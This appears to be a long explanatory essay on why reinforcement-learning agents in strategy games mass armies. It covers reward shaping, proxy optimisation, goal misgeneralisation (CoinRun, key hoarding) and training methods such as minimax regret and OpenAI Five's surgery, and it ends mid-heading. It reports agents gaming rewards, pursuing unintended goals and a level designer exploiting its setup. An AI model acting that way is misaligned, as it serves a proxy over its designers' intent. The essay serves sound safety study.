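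Suppose the designer tries to encourage the agent to gather an army by giving it 5 points for every turn it has one, instead of deducting 1. Attacking as soon as possible now earns about 1.03 points a turn, but keeping the army forever earns 5. Under the true reward, an agent that never attacks loses a point every turn, the worst possible result. Any reward above 0.99 points a turn, about 1% of the value of a win, is enough to cause this.

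Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: the agent can't collect the big reward often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a promising state that gives no reward. Many strategy games meet both conditions, though potential-based shaping avoids the problem.

The same mistake can occur when people judge the agent's play instead of writing a reward by hand. Someone who compares two positions tends to prefer the one more likely to lead to a win, even if nothing good has happened in it yet. A program that treats these preferences as rewards will reward the agent for being in promising positions. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent trained this way on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

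An agent that hoards an army to collect a bonus is gaming the reward in the narrow sense. Without the bonus, and with the army's cost restored, the incentives in the practice game all favor attacking.

### Is maximising a proxy always harmful?

None of this shows that a proxy must do harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the things that matter. Because resources are limited, maximising the proxy drives the omitted things down to their lowest possible level. Whether this is bad depends on how much those things matter and how low they can go.

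In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, the proxy counts only x, and the two can't both be large because 2ˣ + 2ʸ must stay at or below 20. The best outcome has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. Someone who started with 3 of each loses 1.75, but someone who started with 2 of each gains 0.25 even though the proxy ignores y.

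Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a general condition under which maximising a proxy does harm. Neth objects that the condition shows only what would happen if the things the proxy ignores could fall far enough, and in the example y cannot fall below zero. The condition also requires that there is no limit to how bad outcomes can get, so it cannot apply to a game scored from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, even though a bad proxy can make an agent lose such a game.

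Neth suggests two replacement conditions. The weaker one is that the best achievable outcome keeps at least one of the things the proxy ignores above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present, so this condition guarantees something like a transfer loss. The stronger one is that something the proxy ignores is above its minimum now, and every outcome that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing, which is the kind of loss that Laidlaw and colleagues call reward hacking.

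Neth thinks these conditions are often plausible, so this is not a general defence of proxies, but the conditions have to be checked case by case. For example, a reward for winning ignores speed. If the designer would be just as happy with a slow win, neither condition holds and nothing is lost.

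## Is this goal misgeneralisation?

An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. If two goals earn the same reward in training, the agent may learn either one, and the difference shows only in an environment where pursuing one no longer achieves the other. In a practice game with a passive enemy, agents that build a large army also tend to win, so an agent could learn to pursue a large army instead of a win. But an agent that pursues only the win can also build up a large army before attacking, because waiting was safe against its training opponents.

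### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for agents that learn by reinforcement. After the environment changes, such an agent earns little of the reward it trained on, yet still acts capably, as if it were maximising a different reward. To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. Under one explanation, it is an agent pursuing some goal R. Under the other, it is a device, a fixed rule d that turns inputs into moves and aims at nothing. Each explanation gives the path a probability:

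$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here η is how plausible each goal or rule was before anyone saw the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and the agent explanation gives its paths the higher probability on average.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The calculation gave paths that led straight to where the goal had been in training a 99.99% chance of coming from an agent. Paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route got about 7%. In large games the sums are too big to compute. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out another problem, which is that the definition never specifies what counts as low reward. In the earlier battle against an enemy that gains two units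 a turn, an agent that waits one turn has 4.6 survivors instead of 6, and the definition doesn't settle whether 4.6 is low.

Shah and colleagues give a definition that also covers systems trained in other ways. A model is capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

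One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its view was turned upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When the expert was replaced with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and collected penalties, which is a failure caused by a misgeneralised goal.

The two definitions share four conditions:

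1. The training reward was correct.
2. The environment changed after training.
3. The agent kept its skills.
4. It uses them to pursue a goal the designer did not intend.

The first condition gives a quick way to distinguish these cases from specification gaming. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on its reward in the new environment, whereas specification gaming produces a high score.

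### CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching it earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach.

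In the test, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, Langosco and colleagues also tested with an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so seeing the coin may have had a slight effect. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs and found almost no difference between the visible and invisible coins.

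Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. When just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and raising the share reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues instead varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be placed. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach it anywhere in the level.

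It isn't obvious that 2% should be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly on the right one. With returns scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that always runs right can lose at most 0.02 on average if 2% of levels are distinguishing. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return could therefore leave the wrong goal in place. They prove that this can happen, not that it will, and in CoinRun it mostly didn't. (Their proposed remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short.)

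Other games need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agents kept going to that corner when the cheese was placed elsewhere. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on its location. They stopped relying on it only when the region was quite large.

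Sometimes the wrong goal is only a stage in learning. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained an agent in a similar world with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the top left, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. A test in the middle stage would have shown an agent with the wrong goal, although more of the same training fixed it. If the cheese had been in the corner in every episode, more training could not have helped, because going to the corner would already have earned the full reward.

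### Keys, shields and armies

Two other experiments are closer to massing, because the agent collects something useful and then goes on collecting it after it has enough.

In one game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test mazes reversed that ratio. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying, and left the remaining chests unopened.

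An agent that had merely learned to collect keys before opening chests, a good order when keys were scarce, would also collect too many keys. It is harder to explain this way why the agent chased the pictures, since no sensible plan for opening chests involves doing so. This behaviour suggests that the agent had come to pursue keys for their own sake.

In the other game, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it when a monster caught it. Shields earned no reward, but each one could destroy a monster. Monsters were nearly always around during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved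 almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

Shah and colleagues describe the first agent's goal as collecting apples and shields. That goal was only partly wrong, because the agent still collected a fair number of apples. The behaviour also fits an agent preparing for a danger that has passed.

### Colour or shape?

A description of the learned goal can fit the test results and still be misleading. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

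*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) repeated this experiment in a simpler maze with more than 1,000 agents. Most again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line, which looked like a preference for shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the difference arises because the agent receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can also detect a pure green line, while one that relies on the red channel can't detect it well and goes to the gem.

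Which channel an agent used depended on the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and the training levels. Agents trained in the same way, with equally good results in training, could therefore have opposite preferences. In another 512 agents, exactly one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The channel explanation is incomplete because an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only about 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

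### Predicting goals from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross. Many were then trained in a second stage with a different object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object in each pair it reached first.

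The agents had largely consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near ties. Preferences also persisted after retraining. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds.

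Their model gives each colour and shape a value, and an object is worth the sum of its two values. Training on an object raises both until the object reaches a target. In a simplified version, the target is 1, all values start at 0, and colour and shape learn equally fast:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
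| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the second row, red is already worth 0.5 when training on the cross begins. The total value needs to rise by only another 0.5 to reach the target, and half of that goes to red, so the agent learns to value crosses less than it would have without the earlier stage. Brown and Young saw this effect in their agents. In the full model, the agent learns the values of features at different speeds, generally faster for shapes than for colours, and training on one feature can change the value of another.

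The full model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of cases. A version that used only the last stage of training managed 77.3%, so the earlier stage matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.1%, so order adds very little overall, although it matters more when the two objects share a feature. Brown and Young calculated these percentages on agents they had also used to fit the model, but its error was almost as low for agents they had left out.

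The study used one seed for each training history, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference. The model therefore predicts what a kind of training tends to produce, but it may be wrong about a particular agent. If the result carries over to strategy games, a designer who first trains an agent to build a large army and then trains it to win should expect the agent to keep some of its preference for large armies.

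### Does a massing agent have the wrong goal?

Suppose a designer rewards an agent only for winning, and the practice enemy never grows. Training would eliminate an agent that pursued only a large army, because it would never attack and so never win. But training could produce an agent whose goal is to win with the largest army possible. If later wins are not discounted, this agent can wait until the last safe moment and still win every practice game. In the real game it will also wait, even if it can see the enemy growing and could win now. All four conditions then hold: the reward was right, the enemy changed, the agent still gathers and fights well, and it pursues a larger army instead of winning.

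Another agent may have winning as its only goal and have learned that waiting four turns is safe, which was true in training but is false in the real game. This agent has the right goal but an outdated tactic.

Whether this is goal misgeneralisation depends partly on what the agent can see. If the map hides the enemy until the battle starts, the practice game and the real game look the same up to that point, so no policy could wait in one and attack early in the other. The fault then lies in the practice game rather than the agent's goal, as it did for the delivery agent whose map had no traffic. If the agent can see the enemy grow, a policy of "wait unless the enemy is growing" would have done just as well in the practice game and much better in the real one. Training gave the agent no reason to learn that policy, just as CoinRun gave its agent no reason to learn about coins.

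Whether the agent has the wrong goal affects which repairs will work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. A better model makes such an agent more competent, but if its goal is wrong, it also gets better at pursuing that wrong goal. A massing agent whose goal was to win would stop waiting once it learned to predict the enemy's growth, but one whose goal was a large army might only get better at protecting its build-up.

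Skill and goal can be hard to separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that choosing a target involves judging whether the agent can reach it, and that judgement is a skill. An agent that underestimates small forces will reject an early attack even if its only goal is to win.

### Can behaviour reveal a goal?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a general argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's goal. It treats behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and may make mistakes in doing so. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward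 is.

So an agent that waits four turns and loses fits all of these descriptions:

- It pursues a large army and plans well.
- It pursues a win and wrongly expects the enemy to stay the same size.
- It pursues a defeat and always picks the plan that it rates worst.
- It pursues nothing and follows a fixed rule.

The last two sound silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude them. The fixed rule is among the simplest explanations, and the reversed one is about as simple as the sensible one it reverses. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right either, because an odd enough planner can account for whatever the agent does there. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about human preferences, but their argument doesn't depend on the agent being human.

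The second description is the troublesome one for massing because it is entirely reasonable. False beliefs and unusual preferences often lead to the same behaviour. Someone who goes to one doughnut shop instead of another may like it better, or may not know that the other is open. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people asked to explain choices like this gave both kinds of explanation.

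Shah and colleagues avoid much of the argument by using a weaker definition, which requires only some non-trivial task that the agent performs almost perfectly. The agent need not represent a goal internally or desire anything, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. But the agent with the outdated tactic may then qualify too. It reliably has a large army on turn four, so "have a large army on turn four" is a goal that fits, and the definition no longer separates two cases that a designer would repair differently.

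A stronger reply is to make an assumption about the planner. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) holds that anyone who knows both an agent's behaviour and its planner can work out its preferences. The condition that the agent kept its skills is such an assumption, because it treats the agent as good at getting what it pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that observation alone can't supply this assumption, but they would not object to making it.

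If we assume an agent is competent, testing it in new environments helps show which goal it is pursuing. The CoinRun agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could pass through that wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which rules out the wall as its destination.

Looking inside the network may also help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* proposes a concept of internally represented goals, which need not be visible in any single action. Brown and Young mention that Mini and colleagues looked for such structure inside a maze-solving agent in 2023. But a network need not contain a single goal. The CoinRun network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest when the agent was at the wall,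 whether or not a coin was visible, but the part that chose actions sent the agent straight through.

The objection is correct as a general result, but a designer only needs to distinguish between a few explanations that require different fixes, not find the true goal among all possible ones. The designer can do this with experiments if they assume that the agent is reasonably competent.

### Tests for a massing agent

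The table gives predictions, not results, for five explanations of massing. The first two tests involve no further training. The third involves retraining with the original reward, so that only the environment changes.

| Explanation | Waiting becomes visibly costly | A small force can win at once | Brief retraining in the target | Longer training in the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massing is correct in the target | Masses less once the cost exceeds the benefit | Takes the win | Little change | Little change |
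| The reward is wrong | Keeps massing unless the cost lowers its reward | Passes up the win | Keeps massing | Masses as much or more |
| The learned goal is wrong | Keeps massing | Passes up the win | Soon masses less | Little change |
| The tactic is outdated | Masses less if it recognises the cost | Takes the win | Soon masses less | Little change |
| Training stopped early | No consistent change | Sometimes takes the win | Improves slowly | Improves, and may mass less |

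Whether the agent responds to a visible penalty is the weakest test, because a trained policy doesn't necessarily respond to signs that it is doing badly. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, stress that the agent in the sphere game could observe its own penalties and still followed the wrong bot. Following had always led to reward in training. An agent with an outdated tactic may likewise ignore a penalty it never met in training, and would then look like an agent with the wrong goal.

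The easy win separates those two better. The designer can leave the enemy's base undefended for a few turns in the practice game, where the agent faces the slow enemy it knows. The agent's expectations about timing are then still correct, so an outdated tactic can't explain a refusal to take the win. The opening has to close again and the enemy must be hard to beat afterwards, because otherwise even an agent that pursues only the win loses nothing by waiting. The designer should also check that the agent can recognise an undefended base, for example by giving it a small army and no way to build more.

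A wrong reward and a wrong goal look alike until the agent retrains in the target game. If the reward includes a bonus for every unit, massing units still earns that bonus there, and the agent will keep doing it. If the reward is correct, massing units now makes the agent lose games, and a capable agent should change quickly. The test for specification gaming, correcting the reward and retraining in the practice game, would confirm that the reward was wrong.

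If the agent's behaviour changes quickly during retraining, it was already capable, in Shah and colleagues' sense, of attacking early. The quick change doesn't show why the agent had been waiting, so the third and fourth rows have the same entry. The agent may also keep its old preference. Brown and Young's agents learned to reach their second object but still favoured features of the first, so a retrained agent is worth testing again on a map that appeared in neither stage of training.

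Training an agent for longer in the proxy is mainly useful for detecting unfinished learning. Elliott and colleagues' agent, for example, switched from the corner to the cheese with more training. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is less informative, because the agent may be stuck at a local optimum, as the 2025 Generals.io agent seems to have been. Such an agent may need a different training method more than extra time.

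A real case may fit more than one row. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer can specify the reward badly and the agent can then also generalise badly from it. A massing agent could have both a small bonus for army size in its reward and an outdated sense of timing. Removing the bonus would then reduce the massing without ending it. The random seed also affects what an agent learns, so the designer should test several agents trained by the same procedure with different seeds. If half of them take the easy win and half don't, then which goal an agent learns from the practice game depends on chance.

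## Which training methods produce policies that carry over?

If training an agent entirely in the real game is impractical, a designer can improve the practice game instead. Most methods vary its rules from episode to episode and differ mainly in how they pick the variations. Others start with an easy version and finish with one closer to the real game. How well these methods work depends on whether the variations include what matters in the real game and whether the agent can see which variation it is playing.

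### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation draws the rules of each practice episode at random from a range the designer has chosen. The agent then learns the policy with the best average return over that range. If the range includes the real game, the policy may do well there too, but it can also fail badly there and still have the best average.

In the earlier battle, the agent has ten units and gains one a turn, the enemy has eight, and the agent may wait up to four turns. Suppose the enemy now gains zero, one or two units a turn, with equal probability. An agent that can see the enemy's growth can play each version optimally by waiting four turns against the two slower enemies and attacking the fastest one at once. Without that information, it has to choose one waiting time for all three.

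| Turns waited | Average survivors | Fewest survivors | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6.15 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 5.19 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 5.73 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 6.23 | 0 | 6.0 |

Waiting four turns gives the best average result, so domain randomisation would still produce an agent that waits as long as possible and loses its whole army in a third of its battles. Varying the growth rate stops the agent from massing its army only if it can observe the growth, or if fast-growing enemies are common enough in training.

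### CodeCraft: learning more from a game with the wrong prices

Variation can also help an agent learn the target game itself. According to *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents that trained directly on unmodified CodeCraft often got stuck with poor drone choices and overly defensive tactics. A half-trained agent chooses drones based on how well it can currently use them, and if it stops building a type early on, it never learns what that type is good for.

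Winter's main remedy was to have the program adjust prices after each round of practice games, raising them for drone sizes and parts that the agent built often and lowering them for those it neglected. A second adjustment pulled all prices back towards normal, and the push for variety weakened as training went on. Because CodeCraft charges whole units of resources, a drone priced at 3.7 cost 3 units 30% of the time and 4 units the other 70%.

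Winter varied three other things:

- Maps started tiny, so that even random movement led to fights, and the maximum size grew during training.
- Motherships took up to 16 times the normal damage at first, so that a few badly coordinated drones could destroy one. This multiplier fell to 1 by the end.
- In 30% of games, each side started with two smaller motherships instead of one.

The agent's inputs included the prices, the map size and the damage multiplier. It could therefore learn to play differently under different settings, including those of the normal game, and didn't need one compromise for all of them.

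To find out which variations mattered, Winter removed them in different combinations, usually with eight training runs for each. The resulting agents played on one large map against the two scripted bots and two agents from earlier in the project.

| Variation removed | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Price adjustment | Much weaker against the strongest opponent, about the same against the others |
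| Gradual growth of the map | Somewhat weaker |
| Extra damage to motherships | Stronger, as long as another variation remained |

Without the price adjustment, agents specialised in a narrower mix of drones, and one of the earlier agents happened to build a mix that countered it. If Winter had tested only against the weaker opponents, the most useful variation would have looked almost worthless. The comparisons somewhat favour the full method, because Winter tuned the training settings for it and could not retune them for the other versions.

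The variation also had to be much larger than Winter first assumed. Early versions chose from a few fixed possibilities, and large or continuous ranges led to the breakthrough. Too much variation slows learning, though, because the agent spends time in situations that never occur in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber found a similar trade-off when they added noise to their model of Doom.

Training with prices that differ from the real game's can work better than training on the real game, because training often gets stuck and the changed prices can help an agent keep improving. AlphaStar copied human games before it learned StarCraft II by playing. Winter expects that varied prices and growing maps would let an agent skip that step, but has not had the computing power to try it.

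### OpenAI Five: a game that kept changing

OpenAI Five, the agent that beat the Dota 2 world champions, also had trouble with massing. In Dota 2, three paths, or lanes, connect the two teams' bases, and each team has five characters, called heroes. Berner and colleagues report that at one stage all five of the agent's heroes stayed together in a single lane and fought whoever came. This brought quick gains but gave up the resources in the other two lanes.

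The team responded by assigning each hero to certain lanes at random and penalising it for leaving them. They later compared training with and without this rule and found little difference, so the problem might have gone away by itself. Early versions also preferred big group fights to gathering resources, and fell far behind if the enemy avoided those fights. Later versions gathered resources when they were behind.

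Other variations were meant to help the agent discover things it would otherwise avoid. Roshan, a powerful neutral creature, beat the agent's heroes so reliably early on that they learned to stay away, and they would have kept avoiding it even after they became strong enough to win. The researchers set Roshan's health at random between zero and the normal amount so that weak heroes could sometimes beat it.

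The agent was limited to 17 heroes and did not choose which items to buy. A script bought a fixed set of items for each hero, so the team randomly varied those purchases during training to prepare the agent for people who bought something else.

Berner and colleagues tested how much harder it would be to support more heroes by training agents with hero pools of different sizes and comparing their early progress. Training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. They suggest that a full training run might have reached similar skill with about 20% more time, but they note that the slowdown could get worse later on. Because the test games used only five heroes, the result is good evidence that a larger pool slows learning only a little in games the agent already practises, but it doesn't show how well the agent played the other 75 heroes.

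#### Changing the rules without starting again

During the ten months of training, the game's publisher released new versions and the team added items and actions. Restarting training after each change would have been too expensive, so the team used a method they called surgery to modify the trained network more than twenty times.

When the agent needed a new input, such as the time until a creature appears, the team added connections for it with a strength of zero, so the modified network played exactly as before. Training then strengthened the connections if the input was useful.

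New actions and rules needed more care. Dota 2 lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back at once, and a script originally made this decision. When the team handed it to the agent in every game at the same time, the agent decided badly, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which every player decided badly. The team learned to introduce such changes in a small share of games and slowly raise that share to 100%. If the agent's skill fell, they went back and raised the share more slowly. With this method, the team could switch to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the world champions.

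Afterwards, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final rules and network. It took two months and about 20% of the first agent's computation, and it won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. Training through a long series of rule changes had apparently kept the first agent from becoming as strong as it could have. But the team had also used the first run to try many experimental settings that turned out badly, so the rule changes may account for only part of the gap.

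Training with one item, Divine Rapier, suggests that starting with a simpler game can help. Divine Rapier is a powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies, and the enemy can pick it up. The first agent encountered it only after five months. In work on Rerun, when the item was available from the start, agents could get steadily worse as they began to use it, while agents that couldn't buy it kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item was so valuable to whichever side held it that it made the rewards too erratic to learn from.

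### Minimax regret

Average return gives little weight to rare situations. Minimax regret instead asks for the policy whose worst shortfall is smallest. Write θ for a level, meaning one particular setting of the map and rules, and $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the average return of policy π there. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_\theta(\pi') - J_\theta(\pi)\Big].$$

The part in brackets is the regret in level θ. In the battle with hidden growth, the best single waiting time by this standard is one turn, which never falls more than 3.9 survivors short of the best possible result. Maximizing the worst-case return, another cautious objective, would mean attacking at once.

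Regret has an advantage over worst-case return when some levels are impossible. Every policy gets zero in a level that nobody can win, so all policies have the same worst-case return, and maximizing it doesn't favor good policies over bad ones. Regret in that level is also zero, so a minimax-regret objective depends instead on levels where the agent could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use minimax regret to counter goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun, an agent that always runs right loses very little reward on average if few levels place the coin anywhere but the right-hand end. Under minimax regret, the training program can fill training with those levels, so that ignoring the coin loses the agent much more reward.

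They prove that if a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average return is within ε of the best possible in any mixture of levels from the range. The proof is short if the agent can see which level it is in. Some policy then plays every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is also at most ε, however common each level becomes after training.

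When part of the level is hidden, even the best policy has some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount, which can be as much as 3.9 survivors in the battle above.

### How well does it work in practice?

No training program can search every level for the worst one, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two approximations. Prioritised level replay generates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest estimates for the agent to practise on. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels, which lets it try levels similar to a useful one.

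They compared both with domain randomisation in three maze games. In the first, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of the earlier keys-and-chests game, usually with 3 keys and 10 chests in training and with 10 keys and 3 chests in the test.

A small share of the practice levels separated the intended goal from the wrong one, and the researchers varied this share between 0.001% and 10%. Domain randomisation needed about 10% in the first and third games and 1% in the second before the agent learned the intended goal. In the first game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less, usually by training the agent on the rare levels far more often than random sampling would.

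The methods failed when revealing levels were so rare that the program seldom or never came across one to store. If there are no such levels, prioritised replay has nothing to find, and ACCEL can succeed only if its edits create one.

The other failure came from the estimate of regret. In most games nobody knows the best possible return, so the program used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. When a maze has only three chests, an unskilled agent seldom opens many of them by luck, so the estimated regret is small even though a much better return is possible. In the keys game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation. When the researchers gave ACCEL the true best return, calculated by a separate program, the agent learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share they tried.

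The estimate could be wrong in the same way for a massing agent. If the agent has never won with an early attack, its highest recorded return comes from its slower wins, so waiting does not seem to lower the return.

### When the level designer helps one of the agents

PAIRED, an earlier method, estimates regret by training two agents at once on levels created by a third program, the level designer. One agent, the protagonist, is the one the researchers want to train, and the other, the antagonist, stands in for a perfect player. The estimated regret is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. The antagonist and the level designer earn reward for making this difference large, and the protagonist earns reward for making it small. The designer earns nothing for an impossible level because both agents fail.

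Dennis and colleagues, who developed PAIRED, tried it on a simulated robot whose joint resistance the level designer could change during an episode. Training failed. Dharna and colleagues report that the designer applied much stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easy for the antagonist. The difference between their returns grew but no longer measured anything the protagonist could learn.

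The researchers never fully established how the designer told the two apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was in control. The antagonist may even have learned to return to positions that identified it. Choosing the forces before the episode and using the same ones for both agents would prevent the designer from using the robot's position in this way.

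### When harder levels teach the wrong odds

A subtler drawback of choosing levels for their difficulty is that it changes how often some features appear in training. When the agent can't see one of these features, it has to act on how likely the feature is. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) set out to correct this problem in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

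Suppose 90% of real enemies gain one unit a turn, 10% gain two, and the agent can't tell which it faces. Waiting four turns leaves 6.5 survivors on average and attacking at once leaves 6, so the agent should wait. But if the training program makes half of the practice enemies gain two units a turn, waiting leaves an average of only 3.6 survivors in training. The agent learns to attack at once and loses half a survivor on average per real battle. The selected levels make it too hasty, which is the opposite of the original fault.

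Jiang and colleagues first tested a game in which the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is right 70% of the time and then earns 3 points, while the banana is right 30% of the time and then earns 10. The best policy is always to choose the banana, which averages 3.0 points against 2.1 for the apple. Agents trained with ordinary prioritised replay did worst, because the method could also select levels by which fruit was right, and so the better choice kept changing during training. Domain randomisation kept the right odds, but its agents rarely learned to get through the rooms, and their average score levelled off at about 1 point. Agents did best when the number of rooms was selected by difficulty and the right fruit was drawn at its true odds.

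That simple fix is less suitable when the agent needs practice with the rare case. The second test was a racing game in which, on average, about 6% of a track has ice that the driver can't see. If practice tracks have realistic amounts of ice, the agent gets little experience of driving on it.

The proposed correction, SAMPLR, lets the training program choose icy tracks but changes what the agent learns from them. At each step, the agent picks an action based on what it has seen so far. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed and redraws the hidden ice, with realistic odds given what has happened on this track so far. The agent learns from the result of its action in this second simulator, so it practises the awkward situations that icy tracks produce without learning to expect ice everywhere.

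The table shows average returns on Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not seen in training.

| Ice on the track | Domain randomisation | Prioritised replay | Replay with realistic ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mixture | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

Uncorrected replay came last in every row. It gave the drivers less practice on ice than the other methods did, so excessive caution does not explain the result. Returns are higher on dry tracks, so mistakes there lost more points and produced higher estimates of regret, which led replay to select those tracks more often.

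SAMPLR was no better than the simple fix on the realistic mixture. It did better on very icy tracks, but under the odds in the experiment only about one track in 2,000 is more than 40% ice. Whether that advantage is worth the extra work depends on how bad a failure on such a track would be. SAMPLR also needs a simulator that can be set to an exact state, and the designer has to know or estimate the real odds.

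### Solving the easy version first

Some games are so hard to explore that varying the rules isn't enough. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues developed for Atari games with very rare rewards, works in two stages. In the first, the program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, reloads the saved game and tries random actions from there. Because it never has to play its way back, it can build very long sequences of moves that lead to a high score.

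A recorded sequence of moves is useless as soon as anything in the game varies, so in the second stage an agent practises with randomness switched on and learns to match the recorded result. It can start near the end of the recording, where only a few more moves are needed, and start earlier as it improves. Agents trained this way averaged more than 40,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where many earlier learning programs scored nothing.

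The second stage makes the agent robust only to the kinds of variation it includes. If the recorded plan is to wait four turns and then attack, training with random delays in the controls would make the agent carry out the same plan more reliably. If the second stage used the real enemy, which gains two units a turn, the agent would start from a plan that loses.

### Finishing in the target

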